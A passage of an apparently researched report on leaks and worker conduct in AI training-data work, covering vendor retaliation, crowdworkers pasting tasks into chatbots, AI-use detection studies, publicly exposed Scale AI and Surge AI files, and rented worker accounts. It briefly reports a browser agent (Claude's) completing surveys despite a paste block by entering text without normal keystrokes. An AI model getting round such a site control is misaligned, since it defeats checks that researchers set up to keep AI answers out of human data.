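The vendor can close a worker's account immediately, without going to court. HumanSignal can do so "with or without cause", and can withhold payment for the tasks involved in a breach. Toloka gives workers time to correct some violations, but nobody can undo a disclosure. Under Outlier's rules, which apply across Scale AI's platforms, a worker could lose several sources of work over one violation.

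Suppose an American reviewer earns $1,000 a week. She thinks that if she talks to a reporter there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $50,000, and a 50% chance that the vendor will identify her and cut her off for ten weeks before she finds similar work. The expected costs are:

Lawsuit: 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

Lost work: 0.5 × 10 × $1,000 = $5,000

The probabilities are invented, but the lawsuit would have to be ten times as likely as assumed to cost her as much, on average, as losing the work. Immunity from trade secret claims would reduce only the smaller risk, that of a lawsuit. An effective ban on retaliation would reduce the risk of losing the work, if she could prove why she lost it.

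Proving retaliation can be very difficult when vendors end projects all the time. Ruth Fowler lost seven in about three months without leaking anything. A worker who reports a problem on Monday and loses her project on Friday may be right to suspect retaliation, but the vendor can say that the client had finished with the work. Under the Senate bill, she would need to show only that her report contributed to the decision to drop her, and the vendor would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

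She may also have lost her records. Under Figure Eight's older terms, when the company closed a contributor's account, the contributor lost access to messages and files as well as tasks. Without those records, she would find it much harder to show that her manager had praised her work a few days before she made the report.

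## Workers who paste tasks into outside chatbots, from 2023

A worker who pastes a task into an outside chatbot gives the developer's material to the company that runs the chatbot, though the worker probably doesn't think of this as a leak. Workers can lose their accounts for using a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor on OpenAI's projects who said this was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP".

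### Why workers do it

The most obvious reason workers paste tasks into chatbots is money. A worker who gets $1 for a summary that takes four minutes earns $15 an hour. If ChatGPT writes it and she submits it after two minutes, she earns $30 an hour. Time limits also encourage the practice, as they did for the retail expert who gave her inventory task to ChatGPT and Copilot.

Chatbots may save less time than workers expect. In a 2023 trial reported in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, people who admitted using a chatbot spent 22% less time on the task than those who didn't. But in a short survey studied in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), suspected chatbot users were slower, taking a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. That difference could be due to chance, or it could mean that some people want to save effort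 more than time. A contractor who lost an OpenAI project for using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and described feeling no joy in the work.

Other workers need help with English. A former manager at Remotasks recalled that people on a Google project were often not native speakers, although the client wanted experts. Such a worker might ask a chatbot to explain the guidelines or correct her grammar. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 participants in online studies who used chatbots to polish their answers rather than create them, a difference the client can't detect from the finished text.

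### What leaves with the text

How much a worker discloses depends on what she asks the chatbot to do. If she is comparing two answers and only wants the spelling fixed in her explanation, she might paste just "Response B ignores the user's budget", which reveals almost nothing. If she asks which answer is better, she has to paste the prompt and both answers, and perhaps the page of guidelines that defines "better". The chatbot's provider then has two answers from a model that may be unreleased, plus any guidelines she included. If the project uses real conversations, the provider also has a message that a user sent to another company.

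In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) recorded what workers did on a task page. They saw that workers often copied the instructions, and suspected that many were using them as a prompt for ChatGPT.

Grammar checkers, translation services and AI detectors can receive the same material. If a reviewer suspects a colleague of using ChatGPT and pastes the colleague's work into a detection website, the reviewer has sent the task to another company.

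### Where the text goes

ChatGPT saves conversations on a personal account to the user's history. If the user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI may also send some user content to outside companies for data annotation. A task that one contractor pastes into ChatGPT could therefore be shown to another contractor on a project like Project Lily, possibly one working for the same vendor.

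A worker can reduce this risk by switching off training, though that covers only new conversations. Even then, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if she clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, which a professional rater could easily do. Temporary chats aren't used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts or its API by default, but someone using a chatbot secretly is more likely to have a personal account.

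Google also has people, including some from outside firms, review part of what users type into Gemini, and asks users not to enter confidential information. Under the November 2024 version of its notice, Google kept reviewed conversations for up to three years, separately from the user's account, so a worker who had pasted in a task couldn't remove a reviewed copy by deleting the chat.

The most awkward case is a worker who gives one developer's task to its rival. This probably happened on Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project for Google. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, summarizes internal documents obtained by Inc., which describe contributors submitting "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024. AI-written submissions were so common that Scale AI advised supervisors to check for them with a detector called ZeroGPT. If the contributors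 used ChatGPT, they probably gave OpenAI prompts from Google's project. Scale AI replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Those safeguards could protect Google from bad data, but they would not have prevented the leak, because workers would have pasted the prompts into the chatbot before submitting anything to Scale AI.

It is much less clear that OpenAI gained from this. A pasted prompt isn't labeled as Google's, and OpenAI would have had to notice it among an enormous number of ordinary requests. OpenAI's stated reasons for letting people read conversations don't include studying competitors, though "to improve model performance" is broad. Training on a single prompt would probably make no visible difference to a model. A rival could learn more if hundreds of workers pasted the same guidelines, since the repetition would make the project easier to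 spot. All of this is inference from the providers' policies. Researchers have directly measured only how often workers use chatbots.

### How many crowdworkers use chatbots

The first measurement dates from around June 1, 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They analyzed 46 summaries from 44 workers. To find the AI-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier was right at least 97% of the time in tests.

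The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written. It rated 15 of the 46 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The study's estimate of 33–46% comes from these two counts. With so few summaries, even the lower figure has a margin of error from 20% to 45%.

The keystroke records, which the classifier never saw, supported the result. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and all five counted as human-written under the stricter count. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because many workers copied phrases from the abstract. But 13 of the summaries with pasted text shared little wording with the abstract, and the classifier marked 10 of those as AI-written.

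Summarizing is an almost ideal task for a chatbot, so the figure doesn't apply to every task. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform for academic studies. They estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) that about 35% used AI.

Xu and Malkin took a more recent measurement in July and August 2025, when they gave Americans a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", text from the chatbot's page, then deleted those words before submitting.

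| Date | Platform | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarizing | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summarizing | About 35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Opinion survey | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Opinion survey | 83.7% |

The table doesn't show that chatbot use fell on Prolific, because both the task and the method of detection changed. The Mechanical Turk figure for 2025 may not describe ordinary workers. About 41% of the participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that groups were filling in surveys together. Some of those who admitted using AI may also have been clicking at random.

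*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers up to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

These studies don't measure what happens at a firm like Mercor, whose contractors sign stricter agreements and often earn far more. The people in the experiments also didn't disclose any secrets, because the tasks used published medical abstracts and questions about drones.

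### The September 2026 dismissals

The best evidence about developers' own projects comes from 404 Media. On September 22, 2026, eight days after revealing Project Lily, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. Two of the three workers he interviewed said this had happened, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Cox also had internal documents, one of which indicated that a project could involve more than 10,000 contractors.

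Nobody gave Cox a count of the contractors who used AI, so the share could be 2% or 40%. In Slack channels, people posted examples and asked, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer was usually yes, but people presumably posted only examples that looked suspicious. Posting an example also shows the task to everyone in the channel, which weakens task fragmentation.

Some contractors review the work of others, and their guidelines forbid them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that detectors "are not reliable". Reviewers also can't use AI for their own comments, including Grammarly and AI translation. They should look for repetitive words, too many dashes and very fast work, and "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell workers why they suspect them, since the workers could then hide their AI use better.

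Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman had told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors using AI to rate AI outputs.

These rules mostly protect the quality of the data. If a contractor on an OpenAI project uses ChatGPT, the text goes back to OpenAI, which already had it, but OpenAI pays for a person's opinion and gets its own model's. If the contractor uses Gemini or Claude, a competitor also receives the task. Even the damage to quality is hard to establish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points out that the evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI's models got worse. Human ratings can be worthless too. Another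 contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose.

### Blocking and recording pasted text

In July 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to stop people using chatbots. They divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups and gave them the medical abstracts to summarize. Some groups got a direct request not to use AI, while others got only a hint about using their own words. Some saw the abstract as an image, and others couldn't copy or paste. With no measures, estimated AI use was 27.6%. A direct request alone lowered it to 24.0%, blocking copying and pasting alone lowered it to 24.1%, and the two together lowered it to 15.8%. The hint alone made no difference.

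The strongest combination still left more than half of the AI use in place. Workers who got the direct request also left out more of the abstract's essential keywords. Blocking removes the best evidence, since a vendor can't record pasting that its page doesn't allow. The image would be a weaker obstacle now that chatbots can read pictures. A worker can also photograph her screen with a phone, which leaves no trace in the browser.

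When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk in 2025, they estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used AI, compared with 83.7% without the block. But 29.4% now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Also, 13.7% of responses arrived without keystroke data, probably because people had tampered with the script that collected it.

In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested their survey on three browser agents, AI tools that operate a web page for the user. Perplexity's agent got stuck when it couldn't paste. Claude's agent completed 18 of 30 surveys despite the block on pasting, because it entered text without pasting or producing normal keystrokes. It refused every time the survey asked for answers from real people, and Gemini's agent refused every survey. Such refusals help keep AI answers out of the data, but they don't keep the task secret, because the agent has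 to read the page before it can refuse.

Keystroke records also reveal copying only after it has happened, but they can preserve the exact text, so a vendor can work out which tasks may have leaked. According to The Decoder, the 2023 Mechanical Turk researchers acknowledged that recording people's keystrokes without telling them raises ethical concerns. Xu and Malkin disclosed the recording in their consent form, and people on Mechanical Turk still used chatbots.

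### False accusations

The advice against detectors has some support. In 2023 GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had produced with ChatGPT. Detectors also flag human writing. Turnitin, whose software many universities have used, has given a 4% false positive rate for single sentences, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*

Suppose a vendor checks one submission from each of 10,000 workers. As in the 2025 Prolific survey, 8% of them used AI. The detector catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the others:

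Correctly flagged: 800 × 0.6 = 480

Wrongly flagged: 9,200 × 0.04 = 368

About 43% of the people the detector flags are innocent. If 84% of workers had used AI, as on Mechanical Turk, only about 1% would be. The detector is much less fair to a mostly honest workforce. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false accusation. If the errors are independent, an honest worker who submits 50 tasks has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, so reviewers have good reason to look at the overall pattern.

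People also make mistakes. When two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study judged which survey answers looked AI-written, they missed 11 participants whose pasting or own admission pointed to AI, and suspected six who had shown neither sign. A worker in the position of those six has very little to respond to if the vendor refuses to explain its suspicions.

Clients often punish workers on this sort of evidence. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay. Gizmodo reported that freelance writers had lost jobs because detectors wrongly flagged their work. Scale AI responded more crudely to spam on the Google project, with some memos calling for contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, to be rejected or removed. Honest workers there couldn't do anything about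 it, and some spammers used a VPN to return.

Platforms may accuse workers of a breach without saying what it was. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one Outlier worker described earning roughly $20 to $30 by comparing answers, then losing the account over an unspecified breach of policy. The worker got no proper reply and no pay. The breach may have had nothing to do with using AI.

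### Approved tools

A vendor could instead give workers a chatbot that it or the developer runs, so that the task stays with companies that already have it. Some evidence suggests that this kind of help also improves the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected human preferences to train reward models, found that people working with language models produced better data than people working alone. The advantage was greatest on objective tasks, such as math and programming, where a model with the right tools can check an answer.

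On matters of taste or judgment, a worker who consults a chatbot may simply adopt its opinion. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a way to limit this. Workers compared two AI answers, marked which private details each one leaked, chose the better answer and explained their choice. They saw an AI-written list of the information in each answer only after submitting all this, and the list didn't say which answer was better. They could then correct anything they had overlooked. This protects the worker's independent judgment, but it wouldn't tempt someone who was using ChatGPT to finish sooner, because the help comes after the whole task is done.

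## Vendor documents left open to the public, 2025

In June and July 2025, reporters found that two large data vendors, Scale AI and Surge AI, had left project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The files included Google's instructions for improving its Bard chatbot, prompts for xAI, a list of websites for work on Anthropic's models, and the email addresses of thousands of workers.

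### Why vendors share files by link

Google Docs offers two main ways to share a file. The owner can enter the email address of each person who may open it, or choose "Anyone with the link". The second setting lets anyone who has the file's web address open it without signing in. The owner also decides whether those people can edit the file or only read it.

Naming every reader is a lot of work for a vendor whose workforce changes all the time. Suppose a project has 1,000 workers, and every week 100 leave and 100 others replace them. Someone has to make 200 changes a week to each file's list of readers, or 4,000 changes if the project has 20 files. The vendor can avoid most of this by giving access to a single mailing group and keeping the group up to date. But workers still get locked out of the guidelines if they registered with one email address and are signed in with another, and they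 have to wait for support while the deadline approaches. A link that anyone can open gives every worker access immediately.

In return, the vendor gives up knowing who has read the file. Google shows unidentified visitors to an open document under invented animal names, which wouldn't help much in an investigation. The vendor also can't withdraw one person's access without switching off the link for everyone. After 26 weeks on the imaginary project, 2,600 former workers and 1,000 current ones would be able to open the guidelines. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler lost access to her Google documents when her projects ended in 2026, which suggests that at least some vendors had found a way to control access.

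A stranger can't realistically guess a document's link, which contains a long random string. But workers share links in chats and forums, and one set of instructions often links to several more, so a single forwarded link can expose much of a project.

If anyone can edit the guidelines, someone could also reverse a rule, and hundreds of workers might follow the altered version before the change was noticed. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so the vendor could easily restore the text, but it would still have to find and discard the ratings workers gave in the meantime.

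### Scale AI's open files

Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents, totaling thousands of pages, open to the public. Ticong (2025) summarized the findings on June 25 in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Scale AI had marked some of the files "confidential", and strangers could edit some of them. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky".

At least seven of the files were confidential manuals for work on Google's chatbot, Bard. They described things Bard did badly, such as answering complex questions, and explained how contractors should deal with them. Google had changed Bard's name to Gemini in February 2024, so the manuals were probably more than a year old when Business Insider read them. Link sharing often leaves old files exposed, because a file stays open until somebody remembers to close it and people have little reason to think about the guidelines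 for a finished project.

Scale AI had tried to hide its clients' names with codenames, but it did so inconsistently, and some of the files still had Google's branding on them.

Business Insider had already used Scale AI documents for a story about the same chatbot. On June 13, *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (Rollet, 2025) reported that Google had relied heavily on OpenAI's ChatGPT to improve its own chatbot. The headline quotes an instruction to make Google's chatbot "BETTER than GPT".

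The xAI files described at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, which had 700 prompts meant to improve a chatbot's conversation on a wide range of subjects. Meta's files included labeled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, along with standards for how expressive the speech should be. Anyone who read the files could learn which abilities each company was paying to improve.

Scale AI's public files exposed its workers' information too. Spreadsheets listed contractors' personal Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Others recorded disputes over pay and named people whom Scale AI had "mistakenly banned". Some of these files were also editable, so in principle a stranger could have added a worker to a list of cheats or removed one, though Ticong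 doesn't report that anyone did.

An accusation against a worker does more harm in an open spreadsheet than in a private file, because other vendors could read it. A scammer could also use the lists to impersonate Scale AI in messages to workers in pay disputes. The workers had no way to protect their own information, though vendors require them to protect the client's or risk losing their accounts.

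Scale AI said it was investigating and had "disabled any user's ability to publicly share documents from Scale-managed systems". It then locked down thousands of files, including projects for xAI and for Meta, which had invested $14.3 billion in the vendor a few weeks earlier. According to AllMind's *Scale AI locked down Big Tech client documents*, a summary of Business Insider's second story, people had alerted Scale AI to the problem before the first story. AllMind also reports that the lockdown disrupted work for the company's 240,000 contractors, though that figure is probably the whole workforce, not the number who couldn't work. The disruption helps to explain why a vendor might ignore a warning, since closing the files interrupts work immediately and leaving them open causes the vendor no trouble until somebody reports it.

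Leaving files open could also weaken a vendor's trade secret case, because the vendor would have to show that it took reasonable steps to protect them. A worker accused of leaking one of these manuals could argue that Scale AI had already made it available to anyone with the link. Google might answer that it took reasonable steps itself by requiring Scale AI to keep the manual secret. Either argument could succeed, depending on what Google knew about how Scale AI shared files.

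### Surge AI's safety guidelines

In July 2025 Inc. magazine found an 83-page Surge AI document, "Updated Safety Guidance," on public Google Docs. The guidance was for contractors who judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge AI had last updated the document on July 16, 2024, and took it down after the magazine contacted the company.

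Surge AI introduced the new rules by saying that most of the changes allowed chatbots "to do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It warned workers that they might be misreading the rules if they kept marking answers as unsafe that they personally thought were fine. Many of the examples depend on small differences in wording.

| Subject | The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|---|
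| Burglary | "How do I break into an office building?" | How people break into office buildings, in general terms |
| Guns | Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how types of gun compare |
| Gay people | An essay claiming that they all push an agenda | A request for a joke, if the joke isn't insulting |
| Medicine | Any medical advice | Nothing beyond a disclaimer that refers the user to a professional |

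The burglary rule lets the chatbot mention "looking for unsecured entrances", so someone who rephrases the question gets part of what they first asked for. Anyone who reads the guidelines learns which phrasing works without having to try dozens. The rule may still be a sensible compromise, because novelists and security guards ask the same thing.

Thomas Le Bonniec, the former Siri reviewer, had become a doctoral researcher on digital labor by then. He told Inc. that data work has a "murky, gray zone" of what chatbots may say, and that the difficulty of these decisions contradicts the idea that the workers are unskilled. He was more critical of a rule that workers should mark claims of AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety", which he thought showed a belief in technological solutions built into the model. The rule seems weak evidence for that, because Surge AI could have written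 it while worrying a great deal about advanced AI. It is a rule for classifying text, and a chatbot that repeats a claim about an AI takeover isn't necessarily helping anyone do harm.

A Surge AI spokesperson said the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The original version may be that old, although someone had edited the file a year earlier. The claim about internal research is harder to reconcile with the document's instructions to data workers, unless the research project employed them too.

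It also isn't clear whose chatbot the guidelines were for. Inc. names Google and OpenAI as clients of Surge AI, and Futurism gives Anthropic's Claude as an example of the models Surge's contractors train, but neither connects the 83 pages to a particular developer. The document exposed detailed safety rules but may not have revealed the client, unlike the Scale AI files, which had Google's branding.

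### The list of websites for work on Anthropic's models

Business Insider found another set of Surge AI files later that month, and these did name the client, Anthropic. They covered work to make the company's chatbot sound more natural, keep it from offending people and reduce mistakes in its citations. Surge AI had left them on Google Drive, open to anyone with the link. One was a spreadsheet of websites that workers could and couldn't use.

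*Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) reports that the permitted list had more than 120 sites. They included ten American universities, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cambridge University Press, the US National Archives and a list of United Nations treaties. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 50 barred sites, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

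Tom's Guide guesses that Surge AI barred sites because of copyright or licensing, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic. This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar told Business Insider they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on their content. Surge AI may have avoided the owners it thought most likely to sue, but that doesn't explain why it allowed Harvard and barred Stanford.

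Anthropic said the vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement". The company also said it had not known about the document until that day and couldn't confirm its contents, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Surge AI declined to comment on who had made the list.

If Anthropic's account is right, a vendor's employee decided which sources data workers could use when they wrote material for Claude, and Anthropic found out from a reporter. That makes the leak harder to prevent. A developer can require a vendor to restrict access to the guidelines it supplies, and can check whether the vendor has done so, but it can't check a file it doesn't know exists. Even if it requires the vendor to protect everything connected with the project, it has to trust the vendor to know where everything is.

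Surge AI locked the files soon after Business Insider asked about them. The company said it restricts documents by project and access level "where possible". *Surge AI*, a wiki entry on the company, dates Inc.'s story to July 15 and Business Insider's to July 23. Unless Business Insider contacted the company more than a week before publishing, Surge AI had taken down the safety guidelines but left the Anthropic files open. It had also had a month to learn from Scale AI's leak.

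Business Insider posted both lists online, so they remained available after Surge AI locked the original spreadsheet.

### Who else may have read the files

Nobody has shown that a rival developer or an attacker used the files from Scale AI or Surge AI. Reporters are the only outsiders known to have studied them. This is weak reassurance, because a competitor's employee who opened an unlisted copy would look the same as a new contractor. Scale AI's earlier warnings also mean that other people had noticed the open files before Business Insider wrote about them.

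*Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* (Cox, December 2025) reported that Flock, which runs license plate cameras in thousands of American communities, had left open a web panel that tracked what its data workers were doing. Several people independently pointed Cox's news site, 404 Media, to the panel. Flock had also exposed its training materials, which showed workers how to classify images of people and vehicles in the United States. It had hired the workers through the freelance site Upwork, and some were in the Philippines. The Project Lily guides that Cox saw in 2026 came through a source, so OpenAI could at least look for a person who had access. Flock had no leaker to look for, because it had published the material itself.

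Developers also make this mistake themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left information about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. It compared this to a 2018 case in which the names of new iPhones appeared in a public file on Apple's website hours before the launch.

### Who is behind a worker's account

Limiting access to named accounts solves the problem of open links if the vendor knows who is using each account, but there is good evidence that Scale AI often didn't know.

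Inc. reported on Bulba Experts, the Google project on which Scale AI's contributors submitted AI-written answers. Google wanted people with particular degrees, but a former manager at Scale AI's platform Remotasks said nobody verified the degrees. According to Landymore, the manager told Inc., "There were no background checks whatsoever." Another former worker said that Scale AI "just hired everybody who could breathe". The manager also recalled that the team assigning workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into one group, where they filled all the tasks with junk. Many of the spammers were paid anyway.

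Scale AI called the story inaccurate. Each of those 800 people would already have seen some of Google's tasks, no matter how much of the spam the company caught.

Other people get into AI training platforms by using someone else's account. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts on them, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The vendors ban the trade, and Scale AI's internal documents show that it had fought duplicate accounts for years.

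The trade exists mainly because platforms pay different rates in different countries. A seller in one group advertised an Outlier account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. If a Kenyan worker did all the work and split the money equally with an account owner in Canada, each would get $17.50 an hour. The worker might still earn far more than from a Kenyan account.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* tested how this works. Its reporters invented a Spanish resident called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. A man with a Kenyan number, Felix, offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Outlier looks for VPNs, which hide a user's location, so Felix used a residential proxy to send his traffic through a home internet connection in Spain. He entered Bartolome's phone number, and Outlier sent a text asking for photo identification.

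The reporters stopped there, so they didn't find out whether the account would have passed Outlier's checks. Felix said he got ten false accounts ready for work a day, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Some sellers don't have the accounts they advertise. Bartolome paid another man $70 for an account, then $30 for an extra tool. The man asked for another $50 and never handed over the login. Counting advertisements would therefore overstate the number of strangers doing confidential work.

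The best evidence came from people looking for work. Posing as a Romanian account owner called Tudor, the reporters offered them 40% of an account's earnings. One Kenyan replied that a Canadian owner already gave him 50%, and showed the reporters an account he said he had used the week before. Another sent project names, dates and the address of the Italian proxy he had worked through. A third man, who managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The vendor was evidently catching some of these accounts, though nobody outside the company knows what share.

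These workers seem to have wanted wages rather than secrets, but renting accounts defeats most of the protections a vendor relies on. The account owner accepted the NDA, while the person reading the guidelines may never have seen it. A log of named readers would record someone in Canada when the actual reader was in Nairobi. If a document leaked, the vendor would investigate the wrong person, and closing the account wouldn't stop the real reader from renting another.

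AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks, and whether the trade in accounts could give malicious people access to sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer either question directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting work and that it watches for suspicious behavior afterwards. The initial check can't detect an account owner who passes it and then gives someone else the password.

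## The move from anonymous crowds to paid experts

In 2025 and 2026, developers spent increasing amounts on expert contractors, who are data workers hired for a verified profession or degree. A stranger using someone else's account hardly mattered when the work was outlining shop signs, but it matters much more when the developer is paying for a doctor. These experts are easier to identify than an anonymous crowd and usually have more to lose, but they also see more of each project and understand it better.

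### Why ordinary raters were no longer enough

Crowds were a bargain because majority voting corrected their mistakes. But suppose the workers have to choose between two fluent answers about tax law, and someone without legal training picks the sounder one only 55% of the time. The chance that a majority of three is right is then:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

It would take about 160 such workers to reach 90% accuracy. If each spent half an hour on the question at $15 an hour, a single judgment would cost about $1,200. A tax lawyer who is right 90% of the time would cost $75 for the same half hour at $150 an hour. If most laypeople prefer the wrong answer because it sounds more certain, hiring more of them makes the result worse.

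These figures are invented, but they illustrate how, as models improved, more of the remaining mistakes were ones only a specialist would notice. Writing rubrics demands even more of workers, who have to specify what a good answer contains instead of just recognizing one. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, discussed why developers need rubrics more than raw text on Conversations with Tyler (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). Mercor sells rubrics, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but developers' spending suggests they agree.

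Tasks also got longer, which limits how much task fragmentation can hide from the people doing them. On Katya's first Mercor project, each task took several hours. Chris, a television writer who also talked to Dzieza for *You Could Be Next*, got an offer to write an entire science fiction screenplay for a major AI company.

xAI made the change abruptly. When it laid off about 500 generalist tutors in September 2025, it said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on a project codenamed Mercury. They earned $150 an hour for writing prompts and building the spreadsheets that banks use to analyze restructurings and stock market listings, the kind of work that normally falls to junior bankers.

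### Pay and headcount

According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing present themselves as something like Uber for people who can train AI, and pay some professionals hundreds of dollars an hour. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who can earn $250 an hour helping to develop "decision-support tools". Advisor Perspectives reports rates of up to $1,000 an hour.

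| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Tasks on early crowdwork sites | As little as $1 |
| Labeling toxic text at Sama, 2021–22 | About $1.32 to $2 |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor, 2025 | $21, then $16 |
| Reviewing ChatGPT conversations, 2026 | More than $50 |
| Grading poems through Mercor | $150 |
| Building financial models for OpenAI, 2025 | $150 |
| Advising on dermatology through Mercor | $250 |
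| Highest reported rate, 2026 | $1,000 |

The rates at the bottom of the table are a poor guide to what most people earn. Mercor pays its contractors an average of about $130 a day each, which is less than a former banker's hourly rate. Most of its contractors must therefore have much lower rates, work very few hours, or both.

Mercor has grown extremely fast. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to training data because AI developers kept asking for professionals. The Lowdown Blog reports that it hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg figure of more than $2 million a day in payments to contractors, about half the total that The Star reported in August 2026. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and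 buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks to double that.

The other vendors describe their workforces in ways that are hard to compare. Scale AI had 240,000 contractors in mid-2025 and claims more than 700,000 graduates. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, McKinsey principals and platinum recording artists. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, started offering AI training work in 2025. By that August, it had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each posting attracted 26% more applications. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) also connects the growth of this work to layoffs, and several of the people Dzieza interviewed said they had lost their previous jobs to AI.

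Some highly qualified workers do jobs that are close to old-fashioned crowdwork and don't use their qualifications. Lindsay, the graphic designer, was tagging Instagram videos. A journalist who worked for the vendor Invisible Technologies told the Reuters Institute, in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, that she blurred identifying details in images, labeled data and flagged incorrect language in Urdu and English, and earned more only by completing more tasks.

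The work is also unstable because of how developers buy it. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to recruit chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the project stops while the developer trains on it and checks the result. The developer may then want only organic chemists, or none. If its new instructions make each task slower, the work costs more than the vendor estimated, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to hurry.

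Katya's third Mercor project was almost the same as her first, but paid $8 an hour less and added the requirement to stump the model. Pay for the Instagram work dropped to $16 an hour, below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in such states, but that people already on the project could continue. Unpredictable hours affected even the better-paid workers. In an exchange quoted in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), people who had just received tasks in the evening asked how long the work would last so they would know whether they could sleep. Nobody told them, so they swapped tips for staying awake.

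### Why developers left Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta finalized a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI for 49% of the company, which implies a total value of about $29 billion. Some of Scale AI's most prominent customers, including OpenAI and Google, then phased out their work with it, according to Claims Journal (2025). They had known for years that Scale AI also worked for their competitors, but now a competitor owned almost half of it.

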